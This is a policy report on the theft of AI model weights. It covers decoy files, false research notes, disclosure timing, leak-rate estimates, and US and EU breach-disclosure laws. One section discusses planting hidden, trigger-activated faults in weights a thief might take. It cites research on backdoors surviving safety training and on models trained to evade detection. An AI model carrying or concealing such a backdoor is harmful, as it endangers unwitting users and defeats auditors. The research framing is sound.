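A developer could leave a decoy weight file where an intruder would find it. If the file contains meaningless numbers, the thief will discover this the first time they run it. If it contains a weaker model, they can compare its answers with those of the developer's public service. If the decoy is passed off as an unreleased model, the thief has no public version to compare it with, but they can still test how well it performs. To satisfy them, the decoy would have to be a capable model, which the developer would be giving away.

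A decoy can still waste a thief's time before the thief runs it. A thief who copies slowly to avoid notice might spend three months on a useless file. One who copies at full speed would lose about a day, and one who can test the file on the developer's own machines may lose only minutes.

Decoys may be more useful as alarms than as a way to mislead the thief. If no employee has a reason to open a particular file, anyone who opens it is worth investigating, whether or not they believe its contents. The developer does not need to deceive the thief for long and can evict them as soon as they open the file.

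If the thief is still copying the genuine file, the developer could replace the part not yet copied with weights from another model. But the parts of a model have to fit together, so a file assembled from two models would probably produce nonsense. The thief would then know something had gone wrong, though they might at first blame a faulty transfer.

**False research notes.** A thief cannot check a false account of how to train the next model by running the stolen one. They have to train something, which takes computers and skilled people. They can try most methods on a small model first, so the false lead that would waste the most effort and computing is a method that supposedly works only at large scale. In Merlin's case, specialists needed months to repair a design they thought was genuine, and a laboratory might similarly spend months trying to make a bad training method work.

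False notes fed to the thief would have to agree with whatever the thief can learn about the developer's methods from the stolen weights. The thief could also use the stolen model to look for inconsistencies. The developer's own researchers might find the notes and follow them. To prevent this, the developer would have to tell some of its staff about the deception, and any of them could give it away.

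An intruder who still has access to the network may come back for the next model, and the developer could leave them a version with a hidden fault. This version could pass a first check that exposes most decoys, because the fault would appear only in some circumstances and the model would still answer ordinary questions well. The developer would have to keep it separate from the version it sells, or its customers would get the fault too.

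A state can also try to make the thief distrust a good copy. This follows Weiss's argument that exposure would have led the Soviets to reject genuine goods. It requires only a believable hint that an altered model exists. However often the thief runs the copy, they can't prove that it has no hidden fault, so they might keep it away from military systems or spend months inspecting it.

Unlike the other deceptions, this one works only if the thief hears that someone may have noticed the theft, so it is a poor reason for silence. Its effect is also likely to be limited, because a thief who believes that the developer discovered the theft only after it was finished can assume that the copy is sound. A hint that reaches the thief may also reach the developer's customers, who would wonder whether the model they are paying for has the same fault.

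### Whether a hidden fault would last

Researchers have studied planted faults in models, though mostly because they worry about criminals or dishonest developers planting them. They train a model to behave normally until it meets a particular trigger, such as a phrase or topic, then test whether other people can find or remove the triggered behaviour. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which hidden behaviour survived safety training, and training the model on inputs chosen to provoke the behaviour sometimes hid it without removing it.

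This suggests that a thief could not rely on ordinary retraining to remove a planted fault. But a thief would retrain the model for their own purposes, perhaps much more heavily, and a fault that survives safety training might not survive that. The developer could test some kinds of retraining in advance, but it would not know which kind the thief would use.

Inspecting the model's internals gives the thief a better chance. The same paper describes a contest in which one group trained models with hidden objectives and another tried to find them. Questioning the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, but sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns people can examine, could recover the objectives. These tools require access to the model's internals, which someone who has stolen the weights has and an ordinary customer lacks.

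*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) takes another approach, using further training to expose a hidden behaviour. One test model quotes the Harry Potter villain Voldemort when a user writes obsessively about the books, but not when the user only mentions them. A thief who asked a few questions about Harry Potter would probably see nothing odd. The researchers also trained models to evade their own method, as a state would presumably try to do. They used several families of openly published models, some with about 7 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards.

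A state with stolen weights could assign more people to the search than these researchers did, and it could compare the altered model with a genuine earlier copy. But it would not know whether there was anything to find, and a newer model would differ from an older one in many ways even without tampering. The state would probably look for a fault, since US agencies reported in September 2026 that firms distilling American models test for countermeasures. The developer could not count on a fault staying hidden, and it would need a source in the thief's laboratory to learn when the thief had found it.

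### Harm to others and to trust

The CIA wanted its laboratory to certify that Merlin's firing-set plans could not help Iran. A developer would find it much harder to certify the same of an altered model, because a firing set has one use and a general-purpose model has thousands. If the developer weakens only the model's ability to write malware, the thief can still use it for propaganda or weapons research, but the thief will notice if the model is worse at everything.

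The fault may also reach third states. A thief might sell the model to a friendly government or publish it, and a hospital or electricity company could end up relying on it. If the model occasionally writes insecure code, programmers who know nothing about the theft could put that code into free software that the victim's own companies use. The state could warn the model's users only by revealing the deception, and until it did, they would face a danger that the state had created. An altered model is therefore much harder to justify than false notes, which mainly waste the thieves' time.

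Exposure can also make others doubt genuine evidence. After Sterling's trial made the Merlin cables public, The Jerusalem Post's *CIA sting against Iran's nuclear program could prompt IAEA reassessment* relayed a Bloomberg story that the IAEA might have to reassess its findings about Iran. Carnegie Endowment's *U.S., Iran Explore Option of 10-Year Nuclear Freeze* (2015) quoted Peter Jenkins, a former British envoy to the agency, as saying that hostile intelligence services might plant a "smoking gun" for inspectors to find. Dan Joyner, a law professor quoted by the University of Alabama School of Law, saw a danger in relying on evidence from governments opposed to Iran.

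Inspectors could have read Risen's account of the operation nine years earlier, so the trial mainly supplied official proof. Some observers had already wondered whether Merlin had affected the evidence. Arms Control Wonk (2008), a blog on nuclear weapons, remarked that a news report of a Russian scientist helping Iran with experiments sounded a lot like Merlin. The resemblance is loose, since the CIA's courier left a package in a mailbox, whereas the scientist had supposedly guided the work. But once a government has planted one false document, outsiders have reason to ask whether other documents are false too.

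Allies can become suspicious even when nobody has deceived them. In 1985, after details of the Farewell case appeared in France, Mitterrand came to believe Vetrov had been a CIA plant to test whether France would share the documents. Weiss says Mitterrand was wrong, but Mitterrand dismissed the head of the French service over it. If a government is known for feeding false material to its enemies, its allies could be equally wary when it warns them about a stolen model.

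Planting altered weights can weaken the proof of the theft. If investigators find the developer's model on the thief's computers, the thief can say that the developer's government put it there, which would be partly true of the altered version. The government could still point to the genuine copy, but to show which copy was genuine, it would have to admit that it had made the altered one.

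## How long silence pays and who decides

A government that detects a theft without the thief knowing has an advantage, but it will probably lose that advantage by using it. If it seizes a server or warns an ally, the thief may realize that the theft was detected. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, studied this kind of choice during the Cold War. He asked when a state should use something that works only while the other side is unaware of it, such as a double agent, a broken code or a new weapon.

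### Saving a secret until it matters

Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, uses a dice game to illustrate the problem. Each roll sets the stakes, and the player decides whether to use a surprise now or pay to wait for a better roll. A player who accepts any roll wins $7 on average. Waiting for at least a three raises the average to $8.25, the highest possible, but holding out for a six leads to an average loss of $3. The player should therefore choose a threshold and use the surprise as soon as the stakes reach it.

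Axelrod's examples include the German spies whom Britain turned into double agents during the Second World War. Their British handlers gave them mostly true information to pass on so that Germany would trust them, then used them in 1944 to mislead Germany about where the Allies would land in France. No later occasion was likely to matter as much, so there was little point in saving them.

Axelrod also mentions a disputed story that British leaders let German bombers destroy Coventry in 1940 to protect Ultra, the intelligence Britain got from reading coded German messages. Defending the city would supposedly have revealed that Britain could read them. One popular history tells the story as fact, but Axelrod notes that the historians Michael Howard and David Kahn dispute it. It is therefore poor evidence that governments will accept great harm to protect a secret.

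The model has a later version for computer break-ins, which Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, built around two probabilities. Stealth (S) is the chance that a method of attack will still work next year if the attacker uses it now. Persistence (P) is the chance that it will still work if the attacker leaves it unused. The attacker picks a threshold T and uses the method whenever the stakes, s, reach it. The method is then worth

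V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

where G(T) is the average gain from each use and w, set at 0.9, reduces the value of gains that come a year later.

Suppose the stakes are again the roll of a die, Persistence is 0.8 and Stealth is 0.4. An attacker who waits for at least a three will act two thirds of the time and gain 4.5 on average each time. The method is worth 5.77 to this attacker, compared with 5.47 to one who always uses it and 2.94 to one who waits for a six. If Persistence is just 0.1, the attacker should use the method at once, because it will probably be useless next year. Waiting makes more sense when Persistence is high, when using the method is likely to expose it, and when a few rare events matter far more than the rest.

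Persistence, the chance that an unused exploit will still work later, can change. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that other people independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5 per cent of certain browser flaws within three years, so an attacker could wait with little risk that someone else would find the same flaw. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes how AI could speed up the discovery of such flaws. Governments would then have more reason to quickly use the ones they know about.

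A government that detects a weight theft can use its knowledge of the theft now or save it for later. It might wait until the thief moves the model to a server that police can seize, or tries to steal the developer's next model. Axelrod's dice game is an imperfect comparison, because he assumes that the player's choices don't affect the stakes. A government that waits can raise the stakes, because an undisturbed thief may steal more.

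### A daily rule

Axelrod's player loses only money by waiting, whereas a government's silence can also harm people it has not warned. The rule below adds that harm. It is this reference's own illustration, not a formula that any government has said it uses. A state should stay silent for one more day only if

g > c + pD

Here g is what the state gains that day from containing the theft, gathering intelligence and deceiving the thief, and c is the harm that day to people who could have protected themselves if warned. The chance that the secret leaks that day is p, and D is how much more damage a leak would do than an announcement the state had prepared.

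Suppose 200 people know about the theft and each has a 0.01 per cent chance of leaking it on any given day. The chance of a leak that day is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2 per cent. Suppose also that officials value a day of watching the thief at 10 points, and put the harm to others from a day of silence at 1 point and the damage from a leak at 200 points. The expected harm from a day of silence is then 1 + 0.02 × 200, or 5 points, which is less than the 10 points gained, so they should stay silent. After they evict the thief, a day of silence might be worth only 2 points, which is less than the expected harm, so they should disclose the theft.

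If only 20 people knew, p would be about 0.2 per cent and the right-hand side would fall to 1.4 points, so silence would still be the better choice after the eviction. But a government can't make the other 180 people forget, and it may have needed some of them to carry out the eviction.

| People who know | Chance of a leak each day | Days until a leak is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 per cent | 347 |
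| 200 | 2 per cent | 35 |
| 2,000 | 18 per cent | 4 |

Officials who look only one day ahead can end secrecy too early. Suppose they can evict the thief on Saturday, five days from now, and doing it by surprise is worth 60 points. Until then, they lose about 5 points for each day they wait, or 25 in total, and gain nothing else. The secret has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting until Saturday, so the surprise is worth about 54 points on average. That is more than the 25 they lose, so they should wait. Officials could use the same argument to put off disclosure every week, though, so they should fix the date before they start waiting.

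Officials would have to guess all four quantities. Axelrod thought leaders might be most overconfident in predicting an opponent when the stakes are high. Officials may overestimate g because they are too sure that the thief will stay where they can watch. They may also underestimate c because much of the harm falls on people who have no part in the decision, some of them in other countries.

### How long secrets last

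The 0.01 per cent in the example is an assumption, and the best-known published estimates are far lower. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, set out to show that a faked moon landing or a hidden cure for cancer would involve too many people to stay secret. He used three real secrets that came out to estimate how often people leak.

Grimes estimated leak rates from three secrets that were eventually exposed: PRISM, the internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated to study the disease; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. For each secret, he took the number of people who might have known and the years before exposure, and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by then. His estimates range from about 4 leaks per million people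 a year, for PRISM and Tuskegee, to 245 per million for the FBI.

A 0.01 per cent chance each day adds up to about 3.6 per cent a year, roughly 150 times Grimes's highest rate. A secret shared by 200 people would have an even chance of lasting more than 14 years at his highest rate, and nearly 850 years at his lowest.

Critics have good reason to distrust Grimes's leak rates, because two errors push them in opposite directions and nobody knows which is larger. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that Grimes could include only secrets that had come out, which makes people seem more likely to leak than they are. But Grimes also counted everyone in an institution as knowing the secret, including all 30,000 people at the NSA, when far fewer may have known. This makes each person who knew seem less likely to leak than they were. If only 300 people knew about PRISM, the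 leak rate for that case would be 100 times higher.

Hagen also doubts that three such different cases can yield a general rate. The Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals, and Snowden took great risks to reveal PRISM. One critic of Grimes's paper, writing in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), called its numbers "completely unsupportable" and its mathematics flawed.

One flaw in Grimes's model is that, in some of his examples, the chance that a secret has come out falls as the people who know it die, even though a secret that is out can't become secret again. A later version, in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, avoids this by adding up the risk over time. The correction makes little difference for a group of 200 people over a few months.

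Two more recent breaches are closer to a weight theft. The OPM break-in stayed out of the press for 111 days after US-CERT raised the alarm, though the number of people who knew is not public. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 about the break-in to its messaging system, and *The New York Times* reported it about 15 months later. If 400 people knew, and the chance of exposure had reached one half by the time of that report, each person had about a 0.0004 per cent chance of leaking it on any day. At that rate, a secret shared by 200 people would have an even chance of lasting two and a half years. A weight theft would be bigger news than either breach, so more people might want to talk about it.

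These estimates lead to different policies. If 200 people each have a 0.01 per cent daily chance of leaking, the secret has less than one chance in a thousand of lasting a year, and it makes no sense to save it for a crisis that might come next year. At the OpenAI rate, it has about a 75 per cent chance of lasting that long, so waiting could be worthwhile. A government that wants only two weeks to prepare an eviction can probably keep the secret at either rate. Hagen makes a similar point about conspiracies, many of which need to stay secret only until they have achieved their purpose.

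A thief can also learn a secret that is still hidden from the public, as the Soviets did with Venona. The estimates above all come from public exposures, so they may overstate how long the thief stays unaware.

### How quickly rivals catch up

The value of silence also depends on how long the stolen model stays ahead of what the thief could build or download. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In October 2025, it estimated that the best openly published models were about three months behind the frontier.

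Suppose a thief steals a model seven months ahead of the thief's own, and would otherwise have closed that gap at a steady rate. The stolen model would lose about a sixth of its value as a shortcut after 35 days, about half after 111 days (the time the OPM break-in stayed out of the press), and almost all of it after seven months. A state with no AI industry of its own would gain a longer lead than this thief, unless it could download a model nearly as good.

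Silence tends to harm others most at first, while the victim's investigators are still working inside the network and the victim also has the most to gain from secrecy. During this period, the thief may be the only outsider with a model that can find certain software flaws without any safeguards in the way, so defenders benefit most from a warning. Later, other attackers may have similar models, and defenders will have to prepare for them whether or not they hear about the theft.

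A spy in the thief's laboratory may stay useful after other models have overtaken the stolen one. Officials can then no longer justify secrecy by citing the model's importance, and they have to show that the spy still needs that secrecy.

Embarrassment may grow as the silence goes on. Allies who hear about a theft after two weeks may accept that the government needed time, but after a year they may ask what else it has hidden. This makes D larger in the daily rule, even if the stolen model matters less by then.

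### Who weighs such choices now

American military commanders face a similar choice when they plan to attack a computer system that their own side is spying on. US doctrine calls for an intelligence gain/loss assessment before a cyber operation, where feasible. Planners compare what the operation would achieve with the intelligence they could lose, and consider whether they could get the same result another way.

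Government agencies do not always agree on how long to keep watching an adversary. *The Washington Post* reported in 2010 on a website that the CIA and Saudi Arabia had set up to lure and watch extremists. In 2008 American commanders believed that fighters were using it to plan attacks on US troops in Iraq. The CIA wanted to keep it running for the intelligence, but military specialists shut it down, accidentally disrupting more than 300 other servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas. Agencies could have a similar dispute over a theft of model weights, if one wanted to watch the thief and another wanted to protect the people at risk.

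Civilian departments have a formal say in a related decision. When an American agency finds a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, the government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to report it so the maker can fix it, or keep it secret and use it for spying. The White House published the VEP's charter in November 2017, amid concern that the government was hoarding flaws and had lost control of hacking tools that others then used in large attacks (The Washington Times, 2017).

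The charter gives seats on the review board to the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, State, Treasury, Energy and Commerce, along with the CIA, the White House budget office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA, part of the Defense Department, runs the secretariat. If members can't agree, they vote, and an agency that loses can appeal to a higher level.

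The board considers how widely people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do, and whether users would install a fix. It weighs these against the flaw's value for intelligence, police work or military operations, and asks whether the government could get the same information another way. It also considers relations with companies and foreign partners. The charter favours disclosure unless an agency can show an overriding reason for secrecy, which is a sensible starting point for the theft of model weights too.

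Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, wanted every flaw to go through the process, and noted that the rules for exceptions are classified. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many flaws the board never sees. In 2016 Ari Schwartz and Robert Knake, both former White House officials, proposed moving the secretariat from the NSA to the Department of Homeland Security. The NSA uses such flaws for spying, so it has an interest in what the board decides.

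Michael Daniel, who oversaw the process as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, argues in *After the Flood* (2026) that it has to change because AI will uncover far more flaws. A board that debates each flaw separately could struggle to keep up, and rivals with similar tools may soon find the flaws it keeps secret.

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) could consider an unknown flaw that a thief used to reach a model's weights, but its charter does not cover the decision to disclose the theft itself. Its board also reconsiders a secret flaw only once a year, which would be too slow for a weight theft because a stolen model may lose its whole lead in that time. A similar board for weight thefts would need to review its decision every week or two at first, and again whenever officials evict the thief or lose a source.

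### Telling a real reason from embarrassment

Officials who fear blame for a theft may be tempted to give counterintelligence as their reason for silence, because it sounds more responsible. An American executive order on classified information forbids officials to classify something to hide mistakes or prevent embarrassment, but enforcing that rule requires someone to find out why they classified it.

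A court case from the 1950s shows how hard it can be to check a claim that something must stay secret when nobody reads the evidence. In 1948 an Air Force B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, and three widows sued the government. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, saying that would endanger national security. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted this without looking at the report. In 2000 a victim's daughter found a declassified copy, which described poor maintenance and gave no details of the secret equipment. A court later refused to reopen the case, reasoning that the report could still have revealed something about how the bomber worked. A reviewer of a weight theft would need to see the evidence, including a source's name if the case for silence depends on that source.

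The reviewer can start by asking what would go wrong if the government disclosed the theft today. The answer should be specific enough to test. "The thief would move the stolen weights before Thursday's raid" identifies a particular loss and the day on which the reason for silence ends, whereas "it would harm national security" is too vague. A reason that officials wrote down when they decided to stay silent is more convincing than one they produced after a journalist called. If they have a new reason each time the last one expires, the reviewer should suspect that they simply don't want people to know.

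Officials' behaviour also helps show whether they have a counterintelligence reason for silence. If they want to avoid alerting the thief, they should be watching the thief, limiting who knows and preparing an eviction. If they want to protect a spy, they should be looking for other evidence that would let them warn people without exposing the spy. At OPM, watching the intruder could justify silence only until the eviction of 27 May 2014. A company will find it hard to argue that it kept a theft secret to help counterintelligence if it did not tell its own country's counterintelligence service. OpenAI did not tell the FBI about the 2023 break-in, reportedly because it thought the intruder was a private individual.

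The reviewer should also check whether the secrecy is wider than its stated purpose requires. Protecting a spy may justify hiding who stole the weights, but it is a poor reason to hide that the developer had ignored warnings about its security. Officials could tell a legislative committee about those warnings without mentioning the spy, so if they refuse, they are probably protecting someone else.

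Diplomatic reasons for silence can be harder to distinguish from counterintelligence ones. *Spies in a Barrel* (bin Oslan and Johnson, 2024) presents a model in which states act against foreign spying only when it exceeds a level that both sides tacitly accept. A government following that policy might watch a thief, tell few people and say nothing publicly, just as it would to protect a source. The reviewer would have to ask whether the government planned to act on what it was learning.

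Many cases will involve both a real source and a real embarrassment, so the reviewer can't settle the matter by finding evidence of either. A more useful test is whether officials would still choose silence if the developer's security had been excellent and nobody could be blamed. In the daily rule, this means excluding the value of avoiding embarrassment from g and checking whether the remainder still exceeds the harm and the risk.

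## Laws that require disclosure and the delays they allow

Officials who want to keep a weight theft secret need the developer to stay quiet too, but the law may require the developer to disclose it. Companies in the United States and Europe must report many kinds of break-in, either publicly or confidentially to a government office. Most of these duties are meant to protect investors or personal data, so they are poorly suited to weight theft. But one American rule lets officials delay a public announcement for some of the same reasons a counterintelligence service would give.

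### The four-day rule

Since December 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required public companies to disclose any computer break-in that is material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would think it important. The company must report the break-in under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material, and the filing becomes public immediately.

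The deadline runs from that decision, not from the discovery of the break-in. According to *FBI, DOJ and SEC Publish Guidance on Requesting Delayed Reporting* (Breheny, Fox and colleagues, 2023), a company must decide "without unreasonable delay", but it may need weeks to find out what an intruder took.

The company has to describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business. It doesn't have to name the intruder, and it can leave out technical details if disclosing them would hamper its repairs. But even a two-sentence filing would alert a thief who was still copying the weights.

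The rule applies only to companies that report to the SEC, so a private developer doesn't have to disclose the theft of its best model under it. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft report to the SEC, and Anthropic, which applied for a stock-market listing in 2026, will have to once it sells shares to the public.

### The Attorney General's delay

A company can postpone its filing if the Attorney General finds that disclosure "poses a substantial risk to national security or public safety". The Department of Justice (2023) issued guidelines that December on how it would decide whether a disclosure poses such a risk.

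A company that wants a delay asks the FBI, either directly or through another agency such as CISA. It should ask early, even before it has decided whether the incident is material, because the Attorney General has to act within the same four business days. The FBI consults other agencies and sends the request to the Justice Department with its own assessment. According to Breheny and colleagues, a company still waiting for an answer on the fourth day has to file anyway.

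A government agency can also start the process of delaying disclosure, and it probably would if it learned of a theft from a secret source. The agency first decides whether to tell the company, then asks whether the company would agree to wait. The rule permits a delay but does not require one, so a company that fears shareholder lawsuits could refuse and file on time.

The department bases its decision to allow a delay on whether announcing the break-in would be dangerous. A foreign state's theft of a model capable of helping to build weapons might gravely threaten national security, but officials would still have to show that telling the public would make things worse. The department expects such cases to be uncommon, since most companies can describe an incident in general terms, and it thinks prompt disclosure often helps national security.

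The guidelines list the circumstances in which it expects to find such a risk.

| Ground for delay | Who would probably raise it | How it might apply to a weight theft |
|---|---|---|
| The intruder used a technique with no well-known defence, and publicity could lead to more attacks | The company | Other thieves might use the same flaw against other developers |
| The system holds sensitive government information that publicity would expose to further attack | The company | The developer might do defence or intelligence work |
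| Repairs to critical infrastructure or a critical system would suffer if the intruder knew of the discovery | The company or an agency | The developer might be preparing an eviction |
| Disclosure could reveal a confidential source, or national security or police information | An agency | A spy or an intercept might have revealed the theft |
| The government is about to seize servers, freeze assets or make arrests | An agency | The thief might have left a copy on a server within reach of the police |

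The department's list of reasons for delaying disclosure includes avoiding tipping off the thief and protecting sources, though a developer would have to persuade the department that the machines holding its weights were a critical system. The department considers the risk higher when a company knows about a break-in only because the government told it. A thief who saw the company disclose the break-in could likewise infer that the government had detected it.

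Feeding the thief false material is not a listed reason for delaying disclosure. Officials might still justify a delay by calling the deception an operation against the thief, or by arguing that disclosure would reveal national security information. But a deception can take more than a year to prepare, as Operation Merlin did, and a company can rarely delay a filing for that long.

The first delay lasts up to 30 days from the filing's due date, and the Attorney General can add another 30. In "extraordinary circumstances" the company may get a further 60 days, but only for a risk to national security, not to public safety. After these 120 days, the SEC has to grant any further exemption. The Attorney General can also approve a delay for only part of the information, so a company might announce when a break-in happened while withholding what the intruder took.

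A delay ends when it expires or when the department decides the risk has gone. The agency that recommended the delay must tell the department as soon as it thinks disclosure would be safe. Once the delay ends, the company has four business days to file, and Breheny and colleagues note that a pending request for more time does not extend this deadline.

Under these limits, officials have to justify each extension, or the company must disclose the theft. The limits allow enough time to watch an intruder for 68 days, as happened at OPM, but not enough to protect a spy who might report for years, unless the company can announce the theft in terms that don't lead back to the spy.

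### AT&T's 84 days

On 19 April 2024 AT&T learned that a hacker claimed to have copied its call records. According to AT&T's *Form 8-K* (2024), intruders took files from its workspace on another company's cloud platform from 14 to 25 April. The files covered calls and texts by nearly all of its wireless customers over six months of 2022 and on one day in January 2023. They showed which numbers had been in contact, how often, and for how long in total, but not what anyone had said. Some also identified the phone masts involved, which can show roughly where a caller was.

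The filing gives 6 May as the date of the event it reports, which is probably when AT&T decided that the breach was material. If so, AT&T had to file by 10 May, and the Justice Department approved the first delay the day before that deadline. A full 30-day delay would have lasted until 9 June. On 5 June the department approved a second delay, which could have lasted until 9 July, and AT&T would then have had until 15 July to file. It disclosed the breach on 12 July, 84 days after first learning of it.

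AT&T did not explain why the department had agreed to the delays. It wrote that it was helping law enforcement to arrest the people involved and understood that at least one was already in custody. The police may therefore have wanted to reach the suspects before they found out how much investigators knew. The department may also have wanted to protect informants. In January 2025 Bloomberg reported that the FBI had warned its agents that the stolen records could link them to their confidential sources. If the thieves had not yet realised this, publicity might have led them to search the records for those links.

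AT&T could not make the copied records useless by changing a password, just as a developer could not do so with stolen weights. Its customers could do little to protect themselves either, although someone who had secretly been talking to a journalist might have wanted to know about the theft. The case is a weaker guide to how officials would treat theft by a foreign state, because police could hope to arrest these hackers and had a natural point at which to end the secrecy.

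### How often officials have used the power

Nobody outside the government seems to know how many delays the department has approved. Matthew Olsen, then the assistant attorney general for national security, said in June 2024 that it had approved delays "on a number of occasions", according to Ervine's *Cybersecurity: Delay Provisions Being Used* (2024), a post on a blog for corporate lawyers. He gave no figure. Outsiders may learn of a delay only if the company mentions it when it files.

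A 2025 case comes closer to a weight theft. F5, a Seattle company, makes BIG-IP, a line of equipment and software that many large organisations use to manage network traffic. F5's *Form 8-K* (2025) reports that on 9 August the company learned that a state's hackers had broken in. They had kept their access for a long time and had copied parts of BIG-IP's source code and information about flaws that F5 had not yet announced. The Justice Department approved a delay on 12 September, and F5 disclosed the theft on 15 October, 67 days after learning of the break-in.

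F5 released updates when it disclosed the breach and urged customers to install them as soon as possible, according to CyberScoop's *F5 discloses breach tied to nation-state threat actor*. The same day, CISA ordered federal agencies to check their F5 equipment for weaknesses, Senator Bill Cassidy wrote in *Cassidy letter to F5*. But for the previous 67 days, the thief had known about flaws in customers' equipment that the customers did not know about. F5 wrote that it knew of nobody exploiting those flaws and that none of them was critical, which makes the delay easier to defend.

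CyberScoop attributed the delay to law enforcement considerations, while F5 gave no reason in its filing. F5 could use the time to prepare fixes. An AI developer could not make a stolen model harmless with an update. It could instead use a delay to help software makers find the flaws the model was most likely to exploit, though it would have to tell them something.

Filings under the rule, Item 1.05, more than halved in 2025, according to SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), a letter from five American banking and securities associations. Since May 2024 companies have made about 50 filings on cyber incidents under Item 8.01, a more general heading without the four-day deadline. Some of these companies probably did not consider their incidents material, so they would not have needed the Attorney General's permission to delay disclosure.

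The associations want the SEC to abolish Item 1.05. They argue that it leaves too little time to study an attack and warn others "before adversaries are alerted", and that criminals have threatened to report victims to the SEC unless they pay. They also say the delay process is too slow and complicated for a company under attack, especially if a government shutdown has left the agencies short of staff.

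The groups asking the SEC to drop its fixed deadline for disclosing material incidents have members who would benefit from fewer duties, but they are right that an early announcement can alert an intruder. If the SEC agreed, companies would still have to disclose material incidents under its general rules. However, they would have less reason to call the FBI within days of a theft, and no official would need to review their reasons for waiting.

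### Laws that protect personal data

Other breach laws require companies to notify people whose details an intruder has taken. They usually let investigators ask for a delay, often on easier terms than the SEC's. The associations call the Attorney General's power "substantially narrower" than the delay provisions in most state laws.

| Law | Whom the company tells | Usual deadline | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
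| California's breach law, one of many similar state laws | The people affected | 30 days, since 2026 | Until police decide that notice would no longer hamper a criminal investigation |
| US health-data rule, under the law known as HIPAA | Patients and the health department, plus the media for large breaches | 60 days for patients | For as long as an official specifies in writing, or 30 days on a spoken request |
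| US telecoms rule, as revised in 2023 | The FBI, the Secret Service and the telecoms regulator first, then customers | 7 business days for the authorities, 30 days for customers | 30 days for customers if a federal agency asks, and longer if it thinks necessary |
| The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016 | A data regulator, and the people affected if the risk to them is high | 72 hours for the regulator | National law can limit the duty to tell people, for reasons that include security |

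California allows a delay only for a criminal investigation, whereas the health and telecoms rules also allow one for national security. An official can have a hospital delay disclosure for a month with a phone call, as long as the hospital records who asked. None of the three American laws sets a limit like the SEC's 120 days.

Before the 2023 revision, the telecoms rule required a phone company to tell the FBI and the Secret Service about a breach, then wait seven full business days before telling its customers, which gave investigators a head start in every case. Under the European regulation, too, a company may have to tell the regulator within three days even when it can put off telling the public. A similar arrangement would suit a weight theft, because the government needs to know quickly without the thief learning that the theft has been detected.

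But these laws protect personal data, which model weights do not ordinarily record, so the theft of weights alone would usually trigger none of them. Europe may be an exception, because models can memorise parts of the text they are trained on. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, wrote in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A developer might therefore have to report the theft of a model that could reproduce personal data. These laws would not require it to report the theft of a model that could help design a weapon but could not reproduce personal data.

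### What the AI laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, these incidents include unauthorised access to a model's weights and their exfiltration (removal from the developer's systems), but only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury".

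If a foreign intelligence service copied the most capable model in California, the developer would not have to report it under SB 53 unless somebody got hurt. Even then, the developer would have to discover that the stolen copy had contributed to the injury, which would be difficult if the thief ran it inside a closed facility. By the time anyone made that connection, most of the opportunity to prepare would have passed.

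The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went further. It listed the theft of model weights as a safety incident, according to the National Law Review. The developer would have had to report a theft, even one that caused no injury, if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", as JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains. A theft by a hostile state could well have met that test on the day the developer discovered it.

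Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes how the amendments brought several definitions closer to California's. The *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* page on Kris Yotam's wiki summarises the new definition, under which unauthorised access to weights counts only if it results in death or injury. New York thus gave up the broader duty before the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state kept its 72-hour deadline, so it will hear about thefts sooner than California will, but the law now covers far fewer of them.

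The most demanding rule on stolen weights is in a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 to help developers of general-purpose AI comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed its chapter on safety and security, which commits them to report serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the exfiltration of weights. Signatories have five days to send a first report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Meta, which declined to sign, still has to report serious incidents under the AI Act, but the Act defines these by the harm they cause, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure.

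| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a theft without injury reportable? | No | No | Yes, if the breach is serious |
| Who receives the report? | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| How fast? | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 5 days for a first report |
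| Can the public read it? | No, the law exempts it from records requests | The state can withhold trade secrets and details that would endanger computer security | No, confidentiality rules bind the officials |
| Can a government delay it for security reasons? | No | No, unless a federal rule that the state accepts instead allows it | No |

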